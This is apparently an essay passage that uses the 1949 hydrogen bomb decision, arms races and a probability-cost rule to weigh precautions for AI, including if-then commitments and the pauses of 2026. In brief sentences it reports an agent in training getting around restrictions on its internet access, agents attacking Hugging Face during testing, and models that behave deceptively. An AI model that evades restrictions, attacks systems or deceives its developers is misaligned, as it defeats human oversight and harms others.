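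None of the eight advisers present supported a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally to not building it. They argued that its power had no limit, that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. The advisers did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and in the same report they recommended more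 atomic bombs for battlefield use.

Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, started from the same odds but came to the opposite conclusion. In his November *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) put the chance of success at better than 50-50 and urged the President to go ahead at the highest priority. Another official paper, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, also put the chance of success at better than even, with "no certainty of success", and estimated that development would take at least three years.

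Since both sides accepted roughly the same probability, their quarrel was about the other terms in the rule:

| | Advisers who opposed the weapon | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it can be built | Better than even within five years | Better than even |
| What American restraint would achieve | An example to the world, or a joint pledge | Very little, because the Soviet Union would go ahead |
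| Cost of restraint if the Soviet Union builds one | Small, because atomic bombs can retaliate | Very large |

The precaution here was to hold back. With p at 0.5 and L at 1,000, holding back is worthwhile if r exceeds C/500. Someone who puts C at 5 needs restraint to reduce the expected loss by just over 1%, while someone who puts it at 200 needs a reduction of more than 40%. Strauss wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be dissuaded, so for him r was close to zero. A memorandum published by the State Department, written after the programme had made some progress, says that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have a stock of about a hundred such weapons. Supporters also thought development would be cheap. One of them, in another paper published by the State Department, expected it to cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the wartime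 project had cost.

Truman sided with the supporters at the end of January 1950. Within months, new calculations began to contradict their assumptions. *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952) gives the most detailed account. The programme relied on assumptions from 1946, including that a modest amount of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, would start the reaction, and that the reaction would then spread through pure deuterium. Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant calculated that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller had said. That summer, Fermi and Ulam found that the reaction would probably not spread through pure deuterium. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Bethe concluded that "every important point" of the 1946 programme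 had been wrong.

The idea that worked came in 1951, and Bethe called it "largely accidental". Los Alamos had considered several mechanisms for a planned test and happened to choose one that used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel. This led the theorists to study how the fuel behaved at high density. Ulam had separately proposed using one fission bomb to compress the material of another, in order to save uranium and plutonium. Teller combined the two ideas. Bethe thought that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any scientist other than Teller to give up.

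The new idea changed minds quickly, and when the advisory committee met with the commissioners and the Los Alamos staff in June 1951, everyone favoured pursuing it. Feasibility therefore seems to have mattered more to the opponents than their 1949 report suggested, though by then Truman had already decided to build the weapon and the United States was at war in Korea.

In May 1952, Bethe still could not predict whether the test planned for November would succeed. Teller had wanted to hold it four to six months earlier, a disagreement that was part of what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes as a well-known schism at Los Alamos. In March the laboratory found a problem that required a major redesign, and Bethe believed a test on Teller's schedule would very probably have failed. The device weighed 80 tons, more than any aircraft could carry, and he expected a usable weapon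 to take at least another year and a half.

The United States tested the device successfully on 1 November 1952, and by 1954 it had hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. The advisers' five-year forecast came true through a design none of them had in mind. One success can't show that "better than even" was the right figure, and if Bethe was right about the luck involved, it may have been too high. The advisers were judging what clever people would think of, and in that respect their estimate resembles a forecast about AI more than a calculation of critical mass.

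### A proposal that depended on not knowing

In May 1952 a panel of disarmament consultants, including Bush and Oppenheimer, met at the State Department. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested offering not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Without sending inspectors, the United States could verify whether the Soviets had kept their promise. The panel later argued for postponing the November test, but the government went ahead on schedule.

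Bush's proposal had a better chance before the test than after it. Neither country had a working hydrogen bomb to give up, and an American explosion would show Soviet physicists that such a bomb could work. The advisers of 1949 had similarly written that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon". Waiting for certainty would have destroyed the opportunity for this kind of agreement, because the test that provided certainty was the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

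Stalin might not have accepted. At the same meeting Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official, said that the Soviets regarded disarmament talks as a propaganda forum and did not want progress. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of comparable design in November 1955. The advisers had doubted that it would have one within a decade, but it took six years.

### False alarms and wrong targets

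A government that follows the rule will often prepare for dangers that never arrive. At the break-even probability of 2.5%, it prepares on average 40 times for each danger that turns out to be real, spending 40 × 5 = 200 to prevent a loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. To discredit early preparation, a critic therefore needs to show that false alarms are more frequent or more expensive than the rule allows, not just list them. But the rule leaves out the risk that people will ignore the next warning after several false alarms.

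Early preparation can also fail because it regulates the wrong thing. Ord describes how Britain and the United States tried to control the world's uranium and held about 90% of the high-grade ore by the end of the war. Low-grade ore is so common that this could not have worked for long, and the Soviets sped up their first plutonium reactor by about a year with uranium they found in Germany. In 1949 the advisers thought that the hydrogen bomb would need tritium "in overwhelming probability". A treaty that autumn to limit tritium production would have targeted a design that Los Alamos abandoned less than two years later. The pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted would still have applied, because it covered any weapon of that kind, however it worked.

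Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the amount needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and they advise governments to be ready to replace computing power as the measure instead of just changing the threshold. A rule based on a model's capabilities stays useful longer, but regulators then need a way to test those capabilities, which is much harder than counting computations.

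### Racing against a rival that had stopped

Haydn Belfield, who is himself worried about AI, raises the most serious objection in *Are you really in a race?*. He argues that fear of a German bomb led Szilard and others to campaign for an American one, but Germany decided in 1942 not to build one. German officials thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too late for the war, and that the armaments industry needed the materials and workers more. In Belfield's view, the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade.

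He finds the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, was so sure that war was coming that he didn't join the pension plan. In 1961, American intelligence revised its estimate to four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The United States had rushed to build missiles to match a buildup that the Soviet Union had decided against.

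Belfield probably gives Szilard too much credit for the bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt barely affected the timing, and that a similar committee would have appeared without it. The push to build the bomb came from Britain. This weakens the story about one letter but not most of the argument, because fear of Germany also drove the British work. That fear was reasonable in 1940, when Germany did have a project. The Allies' mistake was doing so little to find out whether the project was continuing.

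An arms race can make r negative in the rule. If building a weapon faster increases the expected loss, then p × r × L is below zero however large p is, and even certainty about the danger would not justify building it. The lead-time argument is a reason to start something early, but it doesn't determine what to start, which is why both Frisch and Peierls and Bohr could use it. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will support a national sprint to build it first because they believe a less careful country is about to do so. He first advises confirming that the other country is really racing.

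### Preparing without a forecast

Several proposals try to avoid the argument about probabilities by tying each precaution to an event. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that developers promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Its worked example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of causing a catastrophe. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept even a determined user from getting that help. It would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer unable to do both should not even keep the model.

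People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon think that it will produce strong safeguards soon, and those who expect it never think that it will cost little more than some testing. The arithmetic supports this. If the developer pays C only when the capability appears, and otherwise pays a small amount m for tests, the commitment is worthwhile when

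p × (r × L − C) > m

With the earlier numbers and m at 0.1, the break-even probability is 0.1 / 195, or about 0.05%. That is fifty times lower than before and below the range of 0.1% to 50%, which was previously too wide to support a decision. On these figures, someone who knows only that p is somewhere in that range should accept the commitment.

The calculation assumes perfect tests, however. Suppose that the tests catch only half of the dangerous models and also raise the alarm for a tenth of the harmless ones. The condition becomes

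p × 0.5 × 195 > 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 5

and the break-even probability rises to about 0.6%, back inside the range. Karnofsky's ideal test would give ordinary people a model and ask them to make a real weapon, which nobody could do. The practical substitutes run from laboratory work with harmless materials, like the trial with 153 novices, down to written questions. Most tests in 2024 were of the written kind, and the trial later showed how badly they can mislead. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by acting when a model comes close to the capability.

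If-then commitments also assume that the developer can install the safeguards in time. Karnofsky concedes that nobody knew how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, or when anyone would find out. A company that expects the capability in three years has to start the research now, so its planning still relies on a forecast. The promise to delay covers the case where that forecast is wrong. Without it, the commitment would depend on the forecast being right, which if-then commitments were supposed to avoid.

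That promise has proved fragile. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing whenever its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause because models have now met or nearly met all the conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. But nobody made those commitments in 2020, and it is easy to write a condition in hindsight that current models satisfy. The narrower lesson is that a condition has to be precise and that somebody other than the developer has to be able to enforce it. Governments could enforce such conditions, and Transformer notes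 that a proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy, which would match possible developments to responses in advance, closely resembles a set of if-then commitments.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, wants governments to use the time after a dangerous capability first appears to strengthen defences, for example by repairing software or screening orders for genetic material. The first model with such a capability is usually expensive and belongs to one of a few companies, and it takes time before cheap copies are available to everyone. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Using it requires no forecast of when the capability will first appear, but the defences must be ready before the interval ends, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's account rivals can match the best models within months. The buffer also offers no protection against accidents with the first system,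 such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that their own company was testing.

### Harms that nobody has observed

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues defend acting on predicted harms by arguing that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. That is true now, after decades of tests, but such predictions were less reliable just before Trinity, when some guesses at the yield were close to zero, and for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Where the prediction was reliable, it rested on a good theory, and there is no such theory for loss of control of AI.

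The report's other examples have the same limitation. Oil companies' climate models from the 1970s and 1980s predicted later warming well, but they used established physics. The closest parallel may be the early internet. Researchers had warned about its weak security for years before a student's program spread out of control in 1988 and infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day. The design proved very difficult to fix afterwards. Even so, we can't conclude that the original design was a mistake without knowing how much the network's growth would have slowed under stricter security.

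Little of the report's advice depends on the comparison. The report says that inaction will be extremely harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but that it doesn't know whether they are. This is a claim about the size of the loss, L, without an estimate of its probability, p, so it can't justify any measure by itself. But most of the measures the report recommends are inexpensive and produce information, such as requiring companies to publish their safety practices, protecting employees who report problems, and collecting reports of harm. Even a low p is enough to justify these measures, and they would help the next government estimate it.

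Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Michael Nielsen has pointed out that the most convincing account would spell out every step, and so may amount to a recipe. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was both a warning and a recipe. The General Advisory Committee faced this problem in 1949, when it wanted to tell the public enough about the hydrogen bomb to explain why the United States should renounce it. It proposed to describe the fuel and the scale of the destruction, but not how the bomb would be ignited or what tritium was for.

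Nielsen's point explains why the argument for a real danger might be vague. It isn't a reason to believe any particular vague argument, since people with no details to withhold could give the same explanation. One solution is to show the details to a few trusted judges, as the British government did with the MAUD Committee. AI companies could do the same with outside evaluators.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

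*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026, proposed outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei wrote that AI systems were already starting to improve their own successors "across the industry", so his case does not depend on predicting when a catastrophe would happen, though it does depend on where the process leads. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A company can take that step alone, with fairly little effort or expense. The other two proposals need the agreement of people who may consider the danger much smaller.

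OpenAI gave a different reason for its own pause that month. After an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would stop training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. This worked like an if-then commitment, except that OpenAI announced the condition after a model had met it.

Opponents mostly dispute what a general slowdown would achieve and what it would cost. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He evidently accepts that a company may have to wait for safeguards but doubts that all companies have to wait together. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions would have to keep getting harsher,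 C would keep rising while r fell.

This is close to the argument Strauss made in 1949, and a more accurate forecast of AI capabilities would not refute it. Even when the danger is certain, one company's pause prevents very little if competitors carry on, though it could prevent a great deal if they are ready to stop. Belfield would tell both sides to find out whether competitors are ready to stop. Bush had an easy way to do that in 1952, because a hydrogen bomb test is hard to hide from other countries. A training run in a data centre is much easier to hide, so rivals could not rely on a promise to slow down AI without inspectors or some new method of checking.
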